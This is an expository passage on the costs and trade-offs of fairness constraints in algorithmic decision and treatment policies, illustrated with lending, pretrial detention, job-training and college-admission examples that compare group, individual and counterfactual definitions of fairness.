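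An invented example shows how much the constraints can differ in their effects. It has two groups of defendants of equal size, with c = 0.5. In the higher-risk group, risk is uniform between 0 and 1. In the lower-risk group, the density falls linearly from 2 at a risk of 0 to 0 at a risk of 1. The figures below give the higher-risk group first, and the loss is relative to the gain over detaining no one.

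| Constraint | Cut-offs | Detention rates | False positive rates | Loss of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50, 0.50 | 50%, 25% | 25%, 12.5% | 0 |
| Equal false positive rates | 0.57, 0.43 | 43%, 32% | 18%, 18% | 3% |
| Equal detention rates | 0.62, 0.38 | 38%, 38% | 15%, 24% | 9% |

Equal detention rates cost three times as much here and reverse the gap in false positives. Among people who would have committed no violent crime, members of the lower-risk group are now more likely to be in jail. An agency that adopts one definition of fairness and hopes to make progress on the other may overshoot.

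### Cut-offs that point the wrong way

*Fairness vs Performance* (2026) examines the best policies for any degree of fairness and for a much wider range of fairness measures. Wilms and Heitz allow a decision to help some people and harm others, compute the average benefit for each group, and score fairness by comparing those averages. They then study the Pareto frontier, the set of policies for which neither fairness nor the decision maker's value can improve without the other getting worse. Every policy on the frontier applies a cut-off for each group to the probability of success. The result covers one fairness score at a time, so it doesn't extend to requiring equal false positive and equal true positive rates together.

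Surprisingly, for some fairness measures, the best policy selects the people in one group whose probability of success is *below* the cut-off.

One of the examples in the paper shows why. A treatment saves patients who have a disease and has severe side effects for those who don't. A patient with probability p of having the disease expects a benefit of 2p − 1. The decision maker gains 1 from treating a sick patient and loses 0.5 from treating a healthy one, an expected value of 1.5p − 0.5, and so without a constraint treats anyone with p above one third. Now suppose that one group benefits more than the other and the constraint puts a price ν on its average benefit. The policy treats a member of that group if

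1.5p − 0.5 − ν(2p − 1) > 0.

A higher p raises the decision maker's value, but it also raises the patient's benefit, which the constraint now penalises. As ν grows from zero, the cut-off falls from one third, and at ν = 0.5 the policy treats the whole group, including people the treatment will probably hurt. Once ν passes 1, even treating everyone doesn't lower the group's average benefit enough, and the policy starts to withhold treatment from the patients most likely to be sick.

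In the simulated population of Wilms and Heitz, the cut-off reverses for every gap in average benefit below 0.18. At full equality, the reversed cut-off gives the decision maker a much higher value than the best pair of ordinary cut-offs. Reversal can't happen under equal treatment rates, because each treated person counts the same towards the constraint whatever their p, so the ranking within the group stays the same. It becomes possible when the decision helps people at some values of p and harms them at others.

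Predictive-value parity can also produce reversed cut-offs. It requires the people a policy selects to succeed equally often in each group, for example that borrowers in both groups repay at the same rate. *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Baumann, Hannák and Heitz, 2022) studies a bank that earns 7 on a repaid loan and loses 3 on a default, so without the constraint it would lend to anyone whose repayment probability is above 0.3. In one simulated population, a group of 20,000 has an average repayment probability of 39% and a group of 2,000 has an average of 60%. The best policy under parity lends to members of the large group above 0.37 and to members of the small group *below* 0.84. Borrowers in both groups then repay 56% of the time.

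Fixing the repayment rate also fixes the average profit per loan, so the bank wants to make as many loans as it can. Lending to everyone in the small group would give a repayment rate of 60%, which is higher than the constraint allows. Turning away the most reliable applicants lowers the rate with the fewest refusals. About 12% of the small group are therefore refused loans, while the bank lends to people who will most likely default. With the distributions that Baumann and colleagues use, the constraint costs the bank roughly 7% of its expected profit.

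The result depends on group size. When the two groups are equally large, the best policy has ordinary cut-offs of 0.44 and 0.08. This policy is troubling for another reason, because it sets the higher cut-off for the group with the lower repayment rate. The pattern was similar in recidivism data. When Baumann and colleagues counted a missed reoffender as ten times as bad as a wrongful detention, the cut-off for all defendants was a risk of 0.15. Predictive-value parity changed it to 0.27 for white defendants and 0.05 for everyone else, so the policy would detain nearly all defendants who weren't white.

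The objection to reversed cut-offs is that they treat people within a group unfairly. A reliable borrower is refused a loan that a less reliable one from the same group gets, only because the reliable borrower's repayment would upset a statistic that must be equal across groups. Baumann and colleagues call this within-group unfairness. They prove that it is unavoidable in all but one of the groups if rejected applicants must also have the same average repayment probability in every group. Baumann (2025) concludes in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* that such cases raise the question of whether the constraints are appropriate at all. A learning algorithm that searches for the best trade-off will tend towards reversed cut-offs without being told to use them, and Wilms and Heitz warn that an opaque model can hide them.

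### When the policy may not use the sensitive attribute

Everything so far lets the agency apply a different cut-off to each group, which the law may forbid. Action fairness rules it out by definition. The policy then has to work with the probability that a person belongs to each group, given their other characteristics. The Lagrangian argument goes through with that probability in place of actual membership, and the policy treats people with characteristics x if

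τ(x) > λ [ P(A | x)/p_A − P(B | x)/p_B ].

Menon and Williamson derive a rule of this kind for classification, in which the cut-off varies from person to person. It is high for people whose records look typical of group A, low for people whose records look typical of group B, and unchanged for people whose records give no information about their group. If the records identify the group perfectly, the rule reduces to the two separate cut-offs. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) shows that the cut-off also needs a correction for each person when there are several sensitive attributes, such as sex and race.

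The job-training example gives an idea of what this restriction can cost. Suppose that the records reveal each person's effect but contain no other clue to the group. Everyone with an effect above 1 must be in A, everyone below −1 must be in B, and in between the two groups are equally common. The unrestricted optimum doesn't need to know the group, so its value is still 0.625. Equal rates now require λ = 1, and the cut-off is 2 for people with effects above 1, zero in the middle, and −2 for people with effects below −1. The resulting policy looks like this:

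| Effect | Possible groups | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | A | Treat |
| 1 to 2 | A | Refuse |
| 0 to 1 | A or B | Treat |
| −1 to 0 | A or B | Refuse |
| −2 to −1 | B | Treat |
| −3 to −2 | B | Refuse |

Half of each group gets a place, as before, but the value is only 0.25. The cost of fairness is therefore 0.375, three times what it was when the policy could use the attribute. The policy refuses people who would gain $1,500 on average and treats people who would lose $1,500, because those are the only people whose group it can identify. Group B gets −0.25 per person, so it is worse off than with no programme.

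The example is extreme because the effect of training and group membership are so closely related. Menon and Williamson relate the size of the trade-off to how closely the predictors of the outcome align with the predictors of the sensitive attribute. If the records included separate information about group membership, such as a postcode unrelated to the effect of training, the policy could use it to come closer to the solution with two cut-offs, which gives up less benefit.

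Real algorithms do seem to find such clues. Wilms and Heitz examined a method by Liu and Vicente that trades accuracy against equal rates without access to the sensitive attribute. They applied it to American census records to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, and sorted people by an estimate of that probability. When the gap between the groups' rates was reduced to five percentage points, the method in effect applied a lower cut-off to one group and a higher one to the other, though the cut-offs were not sharp. Wilms and Heitz present this result from one data set as an anecdote, but it suggests that hiding the attribute may conceal group-specific cut-offs without removing them.

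### When the data are worse for one group

Requiring equal error rates can cause large losses even if two groups differ only in the quality of their records. In *Beyond Blackwell*, van Rooyen (2026) proves this with a small example, presented here as a lending decision. Half of the men and half of the women who apply would repay. The lender sees only a credit report marked "good" or "bad", not the applicant's sex. The constraint is *equalized odds*, which requires both error rates to be the same for men and women.

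If the report is wrong for 5% of men and 5% of women, a lender who follows it makes errors in 5% of cases, satisfies the constraint, and does as well as it would without the constraint. If the report is instead always right for men and wrong for 10% of women, the average error is still 5%, and an unconstrained lender does as well as before.

Under the constraint, however, the lender can no longer use the report. Among people who would default, no men have a good report, but 10% of women do. If a good report improves an applicant's chances at all, women who would default get loans more often than men who would default. To equalise these rates, the lender must lend with the same probability whatever the report says, which raises the error rate from 5% to 50%. The error rate also rises to 50% from any other average above zero and below one half.

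That figure depends on requiring exactly equal error rates from a lender with a single two-valued signal. If the rates may differ by five percentage points, the lowest possible overall error rate is 27.5%, and if they may differ by ten, the constraint does not raise the error rate at all. If the lender may use the applicant's sex, it can equalize the rates by ignoring the report for a random 10% of men, which raises men's error rate to match women's and brings the overall rate to 10%. The constraint then adds 5 percentage points to the overall error rate instead of 45. The whole increase comes from worse decisions about men, and no woman gets a better decision.

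Equal treatment rates would have cost nothing in this example, since half of the men and half of the women have good reports. Better records for women would lower the cost of equalized odds by reducing errors in the group where most errors occur. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also recommend collecting more data to lower error rates while keeping the same cut-off for everyone.

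## What does it cost to equalise benefits instead of decisions?

The job-training policy with equal treatment rates gave half of each group a place, but group A gained $1,000 per person and group B gained nothing. Value fairness compares these benefits instead of the treatment rates. Frauen and colleagues have in mind governments that award scholarships, job training or free health insurance partly to help groups that were underrepresented in the past.

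Write V_s(π) for the average outcome of group s under the policy π. Frauen and colleagues define two forms of value fairness:

- *Envy-free fairness* requires the averages of any two groups to differ by at most a tolerance α, so |V_s(π) − V_s′(π)| ≤ α.
- *Max-min fairness* requires the policy to make the lowest group average as high as possible.

The name "envy-free" comes from problems of dividing goods, where it means that nobody would prefer another person's share to their own. The version for policies instead compares what A's members gain from their treatment with what B's members gain from theirs, even if B's members would have no use for A's treatment. When the job-training programme has enough places, everyone faces the same cut-off of zero, so no member of B would do better under A's rule. There is then no envy in the original sense, but the groups' average gains still differ by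 $1,000.

An agency also has less control over benefits than over places. Bearth and colleagues point out that outcomes depend on how people respond to their assigned treatment, and that some may not take it up.

### Equal gains in the job-training programme

Suppose for now that the two groups would have the same average earnings without the course, so that equal outcomes mean equal gains. Within B, the unrestricted optimum treats exactly the people who would benefit. This gives B a gain of 0.125 per head, the most any policy can give it, so exact equality means cutting A's gain to 0.125.

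| | Unrestricted optimum | Equal treatment rates | Equal gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain per head of A | 1.125 | 1 | 0.125 |
| Gain per head of B | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Policy value | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.125 |

The cost of fairness is $500 per member of the population, or 80% of the gain over treating no one. This is four times the cost of equalising treatment rates, and it makes nobody in B better off.

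The constraint doesn't determine which members of A lose their places. The agency could keep one in nine of A's previous places, chosen by lottery, or keep places only for the 4% of A who would gain most. It could even treat the 60% of A with the lowest effects and turn away everyone who would gain more than about $1,400. All three policies give A an average gain of $125, so they have the same value.

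With a tolerance of α, measured in thousands of dollars, A's gain may exceed B's by α, and the cost is (1 − α)/2. This cost rises linearly as the tolerance shrinks, whereas the cost of equalising treatment rates started near zero and then rose ever faster. Here, each $100 reduction in the gap, including the first, takes an average of $100 from each member of A, which costs $50 per member of the population.

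A straight-line trade-off also makes it hard to reach a compromise by penalising inequality. Frauen and colleagues propose a learning method that maximises the policy value minus λ times the gap. In this example, any λ below 0.5 leaves the unrestricted optimum in place, and any λ above 0.5 removes the gap completely.

### Total outcomes or gains from the policy?

The 80% loss depends on what people are assumed to earn without the course. Frauen and colleagues compare total outcomes, while Viviano and Bradic (2024), in *Fair Policy Targeting*, compare gains over no treatment. This choice can affect the result more than any other part of the calculation.

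Suppose the treatment effects stay the same, but members of B would earn $1,000 more than members of A without the course. The unrestricted optimum then gives both groups the same average earnings, so equalising total outcomes costs nothing. If they would instead earn $1,000 less, equality is impossible. The best policy for B still leaves its average $875 below what A would earn with no course, and the agency can lower A's average by at most $125, by treating only the members of A whom the course would harm.

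An agency responsible only for its own training course might reasonably compare how much each group gains from it. A government concerned about poverty would have to compare the groups' total outcomes, but the course would then have to make up for every other source of inequality between them.

### The levelling-down objection

Philosophers use the term *levelling down* for equality that comes from making some people worse off and nobody better off. Derek Parfit named the levelling-down objection to the view that inequality is bad in itself. That view implies that removing inequality is an improvement in at least one respect, even when it only takes things away, but it is hard to see what has improved if nothing is better for anyone. In the job-training programme, people in A lose a course that was worth $1,500 to them on average, and nobody in B gains anything.

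In a starker toy example from Frauen and colleagues, a student loan benefits everyone who gets it. On the example's scale, women's average outcome is −1 without loans and 0 with them, while men's is 0 without loans and 1.5 with them. Without restrictions, the best policy is to lend to everyone. If the lender may use gender, making the average outcomes exactly equal requires lending to all women and no men. Four fifths of the students are men, so the overall average falls from 1.2 to 0, while women's average stays at 0.

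Egalitarians usually reply that equality is one value among several, so levelling down can be better in one respect but much worse overall, and they need not recommend it. Larry Temkin goes further and rejects the premise that nothing can be better in any respect unless it is better for someone. Many people, for instance, think it bad when the wicked prosper and the good suffer, even if nobody would gain from a change. Someone who accepts that can't dismiss equality merely because it benefits nobody.

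These replies defend equality as an ideal, but they do little to justify the constraint. At α = 0 the constraint puts equality ahead of every other value, which the first reply does not do.

A better defence is that some cases only look like levelling down. If trained members of A compete with members of B for the same jobs, giving A fewer places could raise B's earnings. The formula for the policy value omits this effect because it assumes each person's outcome depends only on their own treatment. An agency that suspects such competition should measure it before concluding that taking places from A helps no one.

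The example also assumes that the agency can distribute only places. If it could tax the gains in A and transfer the money to B without loss, both groups could gain $625 per head without reducing the total gain. In *Equality-Minded Treatment Choice*, Kitagawa and Tetenov (2021) motivate their concern with inequality by pointing to cases where redistribution after treatment isn't feasible.

### Doing the best for the worst-off group

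Max-min fairness costs nothing in the job-training programme when there are enough places. Group B has the smaller gain, and the unrestricted optimum already makes that gain as large as possible. Frauen and colleagues prove that this holds in general if the policy may use the sensitive attribute and can otherwise be any rule at all:

1. For each group separately, find the policy that gives the group its highest average outcome.
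2. Combine these policies, so that each person gets the decision that their own group's policy recommends.
3. Every group is now at its maximum, so the lowest group average is as high as it can be.
4. The policy value is the average of the group values, weighted by group size, so it is at its maximum too.

The combined policy is therefore both max-min fair and an unrestricted optimum. The equal-gains policy is also max-min fair, because it too gives B its maximum of 0.125, but it leaves A $1,000 per head worse off without benefiting B. A learner that maximises only the lowest group average may return either policy, so the agency should break the tie by choosing the one with the higher policy value.

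Frauen and colleagues conclude that max-min fairness is useful only together with action fairness, because on its own it changes nothing. This is correct in the setting they study, but their proof requires that decisions in one group not affect the options in the other. That condition fails when places are limited. It can also fail when the policy class is restricted, for example to shallow decision trees, if the policies in it can't apply a separate rule to each group.

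Suppose again that there are places for only 25% of the population. The unrestricted optimum gives them all to A. Moving some of them to B, and always choosing the people in each group who would gain most, leads to these results:

| Share treated in A, in B | Gain per head of A | Gain per head of B | Gap | Policy value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 0% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 37.5%, 12.5% | 0.844 | 0.094 | 0.75 | 0.469 |
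| 25%, 25% | 0.625 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.375 |

Max-min fairness selects the policy in the last row, which gives a place to everyone in B who would benefit. In this example, that policy also equalises treatment rates, so it loses the same 25% of the unrestricted value.

Most of that cost comes from the second half of the move, which helps B very little. The first half raises B's gain by $94 per head and lowers A's by $156. The second half raises B's gain by only $31 and lowers A's by $219. The last places to move are taken from people who would gain $2,000 and given to people who would gain almost nothing. Under max-min fairness, any such exchange is acceptable as long as the worst-off group gains something. An agency that merely wants to favour B might well stop at the middle row, which gives B three quarters of the possible benefit for a quarter of the cost.

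The baseline also matters. If members of B would earn $2,000 more than members of A without the course, A would be the worst-off group in total earnings, and max-min fairness would leave all the places with A at no cost.

### When the policy may not use the sensitive attribute

Without access to the sensitive attribute, a policy can't give each group its own best rule. If the records reveal each person's treatment effect, as in the job-training example, this restriction doesn't harm max-min fairness, because treating everyone with a positive effect is still best for both groups. A conflict arises when people with the same records need different decisions depending on their group.

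Frauen and colleagues illustrate this with a second example about student loans. Again four fifths of the students are men, and half of each gender have high grades. Students with low grades do better without a loan. Among students with high grades, a loan raises men's average outcome from 0 to 1 but lowers women's from 1 to −1. The main policies compare as follows:

| Who gets a loan | Women's average | Men's average | Policy value |
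|---|---|---|---|
| Men with high grades | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Everyone with high grades | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| A random third of those with high grades | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

If the lender may use gender, the best policy is the first one, which satisfies both forms of value fairness. If it may not, lending to everyone with high grades yields the highest value but harms the women. Max-min fairness then reduces the chance of a loan to one third. In total, the value falls by 0.33, of which 0.2 comes from the ban on using gender and 0.13 from max-min fairness. Max-min fairness partly repairs the harm caused by the ban, but the women are still worse off than under the policy that used their gender.

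The third policy also makes the two averages equal. Frauen and colleagues prove that, with two groups and action fairness, a max-min policy has no gap between the groups if some decision could still change in favour of the worst-off group. If women were worse off under such a policy, a small enough change in their favour would raise their average and still leave men's average above the old minimum. The lowest average would rise, so the original policy could not have been max-min fair.

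The loans that benefit everyone are an exception. Lending to everybody is max-min fair in that case, because no change to a decision could help women, but a gap of 1.5 between men and women remains. Envy-free fairness would withhold loans from students with high grades, because the men among them gain more than the women. This narrows the gap only to 1, which is the difference between men and women when nobody gets a loan. No policy that ignores gender can narrow it further.

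### Efficient policies first, then the fairest of them

Viviano and Bradic propose what they describe as a "first do no harm" approach, which rules out levelling down. They begin with the Pareto frontier of group welfare, the set of policies for which no alternative makes one group better off without making the other worse off. They then choose the least unfair policy in that set.

With two groups, as Opocher explains, one can trace the frontier by maximising

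w W_A(π) + (1 − w) W_B(π)

for different weights w between 0 and 1, where W_A and W_B are the groups' average gains. The unrestricted optimum is on the frontier, because it maximises this sum when the weights equal the groups' shares of the population. In the programme with a shortage of places, equal weights lead to the first row of the table, where A gets every place. Weighting B's gains three times as heavily as A's leads to the middle row, and the last row is the limit as the weight on A approaches zero.

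Treating nobody equalises both treatment rates and gains, but it is off the frontier whenever some other policy would benefit both groups. The equal-gains policy is also off the frontier, because restoring group A's places would help A and harm no one.

The method can leave a good deal of unfairness in place. When the job-training programme has enough places, one policy gives both groups their maximum gain, so the frontier contains no meaningful alternative. Whichever measure of unfairness is used, the method then returns the unrestricted optimum, with its gaps of 50 percentage points in treatment rates and $1,000 in average gains. With places for 25% of the population, it can equalise the treatment rates but can't bring the gap in gains below $500. In the second loan example, the method sacrifices no fairness. If the lender may not use gender, each extra loan to students with high grades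 helps men and harms women, so the frontier includes the policy that makes their averages equal.

The result also depends heavily on how unfairness is measured. Viviano and Bradic allow it to be measured by the gap in treatment rates, the gap in welfare, or the benefit that people could get by misreporting their group. When places are short, the first two measures select the last row of the table, which treats everyone in B who would benefit. The cut-offs in that row are 2 for A and 0 for B, so anyone in A with an effect between 0 and 2 would gain by claiming to belong to B. The misreporting measure therefore selects the first row, where both groups face the same cut-off and no one in B is treated.

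The method also doesn't limit how much average value can be lost for the sake of fairness. It rules out losses that help no group, but it would still take $219 from each member of A to give $31 to each member of B if that reduced the chosen measure of unfairness. Bearth and colleagues work in the opposite order, imposing fairness first and then maximising policy value, which can mean accepting a loss in one group for the sake of equality. They also point out that their approach, unlike that of Viviano and Bradic, works when the sensitive attribute has more than two values.

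### Putting equity into the objective

Parfit contrasted equality with the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. This view gives no reason to level down, because taking something from a well-off person benefits nobody. In policy learning, it suggests changing the objective instead of adding a constraint.

The concave functions of wealth mentioned earlier are one way to do this. Kitagawa and Tetenov's 2021 paper uses people's ranks instead. It replaces the average outcome with

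W(π) = ∫₀¹ Q_π(t) ω(t) dt,

where Q_π(t) is the outcome at rank t under the policy, from the poorest person at t = 0 to the richest at t = 1, and the weight ω(t) falls as t rises. A common choice is ω(t) = 2(1 − t), which gives the *Gini* welfare function. It has a simple interpretation: draw two people at random, count only the lower of their two outcomes, and average over all such draws.

Suppose that half of a population earns $10,000 and the other half $20,000. Under the Gini weights, a small benefit to the poorer half counts three times as much as the same benefit to the richer half. An agency that could raise the earnings of either the poorer half by $100 or the richer half by $250 would choose the poorer half. This is the best policy as measured by W, but it leaves average earnings $75 per head lower than the other option would.

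No weight is negative, so lowering someone's outcome cannot raise W. Moving money from a richer person to a poorer one raises W if their ranks stay the same and the weights fall strictly with rank.

Fan, Qi and Xu (2025), in *Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare*, maximise the average outcome of the worst-off fraction α of the population. Here α is the size of that group, not a tolerance. At α = 1 the objective is the ordinary average, and as α approaches zero it becomes the outcome of the single worst-off person. Outcomes above the α-quantile don't count, so levelling them down doesn't change the objective as long as they stay above it.

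In one of their simulations, treatment raises the average outcome for people whose characteristic X is below 0.6, but also makes outcomes less predictable. The rule that maximises the average treats all of them. At X = 0.6, treatment has no average benefit and more than triples the standard deviation of outcomes, so a rule that protects the worst-off tenth has to stop at a lower X. This second rule produces fewer very bad outcomes and fewer very good ones. Fan and colleagues also applied their method to the job-training study described at the start. Rules aimed at the bottom 25% or 30% of earners did fairly well on a range of objectives, while rules aimed at the bottom 80% or at the average could leave the bottom 25% substantially worse off.

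These objectives need no sensitive attribute, which helps where the law restricts its use, but they guarantee nothing about groups. The gap between two groups may remain even if a policy benefits the poorest people in both equally. *Locally Robust Policy Learning* (2025) extends the approach to inequality of opportunity, meaning differences in outcomes that stem from circumstances people didn't choose, such as their sex or their parents' income. Someone still has to decide how much these differences should count, perhaps by asking the people affected.

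## What does fairness between individuals cost?

The constraints so far compare groups, and a policy can satisfy them while treating two nearly identical people in opposite ways. Under equal treatment rates in the job-training programme, a member of group A who would gain $1,010 gets a place and one who would gain $990 does not. In 2012, Dwork and colleagues proposed a constraint aimed at this problem: people who are similar for the purpose at hand should have similar probabilities of treatment. Formally,

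|π(x) − π(x′)| ≤ L × d(x, x′) for every pair x and x′,

where d(x, x′) measures how different two people's records are, and L is the most that the probability may change per unit of distance. A small L makes the constraint strict. At L = 0 everyone has the same chance of treatment, and as L grows without limit the constraint disappears.

Choosing the distance involves most of the moral judgement. A lender has to decide whether one missed payment separates two applicants more than a large difference in income does, and people can disagree about that as much as about group definitions. If the distance ignores sex, a man and a woman with otherwise identical records are at distance zero, so they must have the same probability of a loan.

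The constraint applies only to probabilities. Xue and colleagues point out that two similar applicants may still get different decisions, because chance determines each one. An applicant who loses the draw may feel no better than one who just missed a cut-off, but a trivial difference in the records no longer decides the outcome.

### Why the best policy uses a lottery near the cut-off

The unrestricted optimum breaks the constraint whenever records can lie arbitrarily close together on opposite sides of its cut-off. The probability of treatment jumps from 0 to 1 at the cut-off, but the constraint allows that change only between records at least 1/L apart. A fair policy that goes from 0 to 1 has to pass through the probabilities in between, so it decides some cases by lottery.

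Xue and colleagues prove that the fair optimum uses the lottery only for people within a distance of 1/L of the boundary, the set of records where the treatment effect is zero. Everyone further away gets the same decision as under the unrestricted optimum.

The cost follows from the earlier formula for lost value, which averages the size of the effect times the change in the decision. Only people in the band around the boundary contribute to this average. The band's width is of order 1/L, so it contains a share of the population of order 1/L. Effects grow in proportion to the distance from the boundary, so within the band they are at most of order 1/L. Multiplying the population share by the effect size gives a loss of order 1/L². Xue and colleagues prove that, for large enough L, the cost lies between two constant multiples of 1/L², so no policy that meets the fairness constraint can make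 it shrink faster as L grows.

The proof assumes that the effect is a linear function of the characteristics, with bounded coefficients. It also assumes that people's records cover the whole range of possible values without extreme crowding in any region, and that the boundary runs through the interior of that range, not just across a corner.

The cost depends on these assumptions. If the records of people on opposite sides of the boundary are at least a distance w apart, the constraint costs nothing once L reaches 1/w. If the effect instead jumps at the boundary, say from −1 to 1, the effects inside the band don't shrink as it narrows, so the cost falls only in proportion to 1/L.

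### A case with an exact answer

Suppose each person's record is a single number x, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the effect of treatment is x − 1/2. The best unrestricted policy treats everyone with x above 1/2 and gains an average of 1/8 per person over treating no one. At L = 0 the policy must treat everyone alike, so it loses the entire gain.

For L up to 1, Xue and colleagues show that one optimal fair policy is the straight line π(x) = 1/2 + L(x − 1/2). Its gain is L times the average of (x − 1/2)², which is L/12, so

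Cost = 1/8 − L/12, for L between 0 and 1.

For larger L, the line reaches 0 and 1 at a distance of 1/(2L) from the cut-off, and the policy is certain beyond that. At a distance t from the cut-off, the effect has size t and the probability is wrong by 1/2 − Lt. Adding up both sides gives

Cost = 2 ∫ t (1/2 − Lt) dt = 1/(24L²), for L above 1,

where the integral runs from 0 to 1/(2L).

| L | Share of people facing a lottery | Cost | Share of the unrestricted gain lost |
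|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.083 | 67% |
| 1 | 100% | 0.042 | 33% |
| 2 | 50% | 0.010 | 8% |
| 4 | 25% | 0.003 | 2% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.0004 | 0.3% |

When L is at least 1, doubling it halves the number of people who face a lottery and quarters the cost. Xue and colleagues found much the same pattern in simulations with one to four characteristics. The cost stayed close to its maximum when L was below about 0.1, and fell roughly in proportion to 1/L² when L was between 3 and 10.

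The welfare loss also depends on the position of the band. An agency might want to treat everyone who benefits and reduce the probability of treatment only below the cut-off. When L is at least 2, such a policy can satisfy the constraint, but its welfare loss is 1/(6L²), four times the minimum, because it treats people whom treatment harms by up to 1/L.

Requiring similar treatment for similar people may not reduce the gap between groups. In the job-training programme, let the distance between two people be the difference between their effects in thousands of dollars, and let L be 0.5. The best fair policy treats everyone with an effect above 1, nobody with an effect below −1, and people with an effect τ in between with probability (1 + τ)/2. This costs $42 per member of the population, but the policy still treats 75% of group A and 25% of group B, as the unrestricted optimum does. Anyone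 who objects to that gap will need a group constraint as well.

### Learning the policy while applying it

These costs apply when the agency already knows the effects. Xue and colleagues also study an agency that has to learn them as it goes. In each of T rounds, it sees one person's d characteristics, chooses between two options and observes only the result of the chosen option. Its policy must satisfy the constraint in every round. Regret here is the total shortfall from the fair optimum over all T rounds.

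Apart from logarithmic factors, the regret of their methods grows like √T with up to three characteristics and like T^((d−2)/(d−1)) with four or more. Without the constraint, it grows like √T for any number of characteristics. They also prove that no method that respects the constraint can make worst-case regret grow more slowly, at least when L is below 1 and the distance adds up the differences in each characteristic. Halving the average regret per round takes about four times as many rounds with three characteristics, eight times as many with four, and 512 times as many with ten.

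The number of characteristics matters because the fair optimum depends on how people's characteristics are distributed, as well as on the effects. In a linear model, finding the unrestricted optimum requires only the sign of the effect, which a few coefficients determine. Finding the fair optimum also requires placing the band. If more people lie just above the boundary than just below it, the policy should shift the band downwards so that fewer people face the wrong probability. The best shift can vary along the boundary, which is a point with one characteristic, a line with two and a surface of d − 1 dimensions with d. The agency has to learn the right probability across that whole surface, and data are sparse when it has many dimensions.

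The symmetrical simulations of Xue and colleagues were an easier case. The right probability was one half everywhere on the boundary, and regret grew roughly as √T even with four characteristics. When they simulated a population in which the right probability varied, regret grew roughly as T^0.65, close to the predicted T^(2/3).

One benefit of the lottery for the learner is that it keeps producing evidence about both options. After an opening phase of coin tosses, the agency can follow its current estimate of the fair optimum without further experiments, as long as enough people have records near the boundary.

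Xue and colleagues also tried their method on American census records and on a set of job applicants. The learner predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 or, in the job data, was employed, and each correct prediction counted as 1. Over 32,768 rounds, loosening the fairness constraint by raising L from 0.25 to 4 increased average accuracy from 74.3% to 76.8% in the census data and from 54.0% to 57.5% in the job data. These differences combine the accuracy lost to the constraint with the accuracy lost while learning. The distance between people is also hard to interpret, because the researchers first compressed a dozen or so characteristics into three composite scores. People with similar scores may differ in ways that an employer or a court would think important.

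### Would the decision have been the same in another group?

Causal definitions compare each person with the person they would have been as a member of another group. The best known is *counterfactual fairness*, which Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. Let D be the decision and D(a′) the decision that would have followed had the person belonged to group a′. Nilforoshan and colleagues write the requirement as

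E[D(a′) | X] = E[D | X].

Among applicants with the same race and test score, a college must admit the same share as it would if their race had been different, along with everything race affects, such as their schooling and hence their scores.

*Path-specific fairness*, the version in the earlier college example, blocks only some of these routes. A college might accept that race affects admission through academic preparation, but not through access to test coaching. Both definitions require specifying what it means to change someone's race. Some researchers change only what the decision maker perceives, such as the name on a job application.

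Requiring counterfactual fairness often lowers the value of the best available policy at least as much as requiring equal treatment rates. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that counterfactual fairness implies equal admission rates in a model of university admissions with no confounding, meaning that no hidden factor influences both group membership and the other variables. In such a model, if the members of one group had belonged to the other, their records would have had the same distribution as those of the other group's actual members. Counterfactual fairness requires each person's chance of admission to stay the same when their group changes, so the two groups' average chances must match.

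Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that demographic parity nearly implies counterfactual fairness. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, shows that it does not. His counterexample is a prediction that measures each person's score relative to the average and spread of their own group. The predictions have the same distribution in both groups. But whether a person would get the same prediction in the other group depends on how their actual score relates to the score they would have had there, and nobody can observe both scores.

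That unobservable relationship can determine the cost. Suppose the job-training agency's records reveal each person's group and treatment effect. Two assumptions about what would happen if someone changed groups both fit these records. Under the first, moving someone from A to B would lower their effect by exactly $2,000. The policy with equal treatment rates has cut-offs of $1,000 in A and −$1,000 in B, so anyone who clears the cut-off in one group would also clear it in the other. The policy is therefore counterfactually fair, and it costs $125 per member of the population. Under the second, a person who changed groups could end up anywhere in the other group's range. The argument given earlier for the college then applies, so the agency must treat everyone with the same probability to be counterfactually fair, and the cost rises to $625, the whole gain.

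### Policies that every decision maker would reject

Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that causal constraints waste value in a wide range of cases. They consider a whole set of decision makers who disagree about diversity. Each of them values admitting an applicant at

u(x) = r(x) + λ, if the applicant belongs to the target group, and u(x) = r(x) otherwise,

where r(x) is the probability of graduating if admitted and λ ≥ 0 is the weight on diversity. A policy is *strongly Pareto dominated* if another policy, with no more places, is strictly better for every decision maker in the set. Their main theorem states that this is true of almost every population under counterfactual fairness, path-specific fairness and two related definitions, which require equal admission rates among applicants with the same potential outcomes.

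The theorem has three main conditions:

- The decision makers agree on how to rank applicants within each group and on whose admission is worthwhile at all. They may disagree about how to weigh one group against another.
- Utilities vary continuously, so no large block of applicants has exactly the same utility.
- If a definition compares only people who share some summary of their records, that summary takes finitely many values.

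"Almost every" has the same technical meaning as before, so the theorem concerns exact fairness.

The proof starts from the fact that any policy that isn't dominated must have one cut-off for each group and fill all the worthwhile places. With two groups, the number of places ties one cut-off to the other, so only one can be chosen freely. But one of the definitions of fairness requires the groups to have equal admission rates both among applicants who would graduate and among those who would not. A single choice of cut-off can meet both requirements only by coincidence, and a slight change in the population would make the rates unequal again.

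Counterfactual predictive parity is less demanding because it requires only that rejected applicants in each group would have graduated at the same rate. This is a single equation, so an undominated policy can sometimes satisfy it. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that no undominated policy does so in one common case, where the target group has the lower average graduation rate and the probabilities of graduating follow a standard family of distributions. They also note that the counting argument applies to ordinary equalized odds, so causality isn't really the source of the problem.

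The college in their simulation has 100,000 applicants, a third of them in the target group, and can admit half. Race affects educational opportunity, which affects preparation and test scores. The college sees only race and test scores. For every causal definition of fairness they tried, another policy produced more graduates and admitted more of the target group. Counterfactual fairness and path-specific fairness again gave every applicant the same chance of admission, one half.

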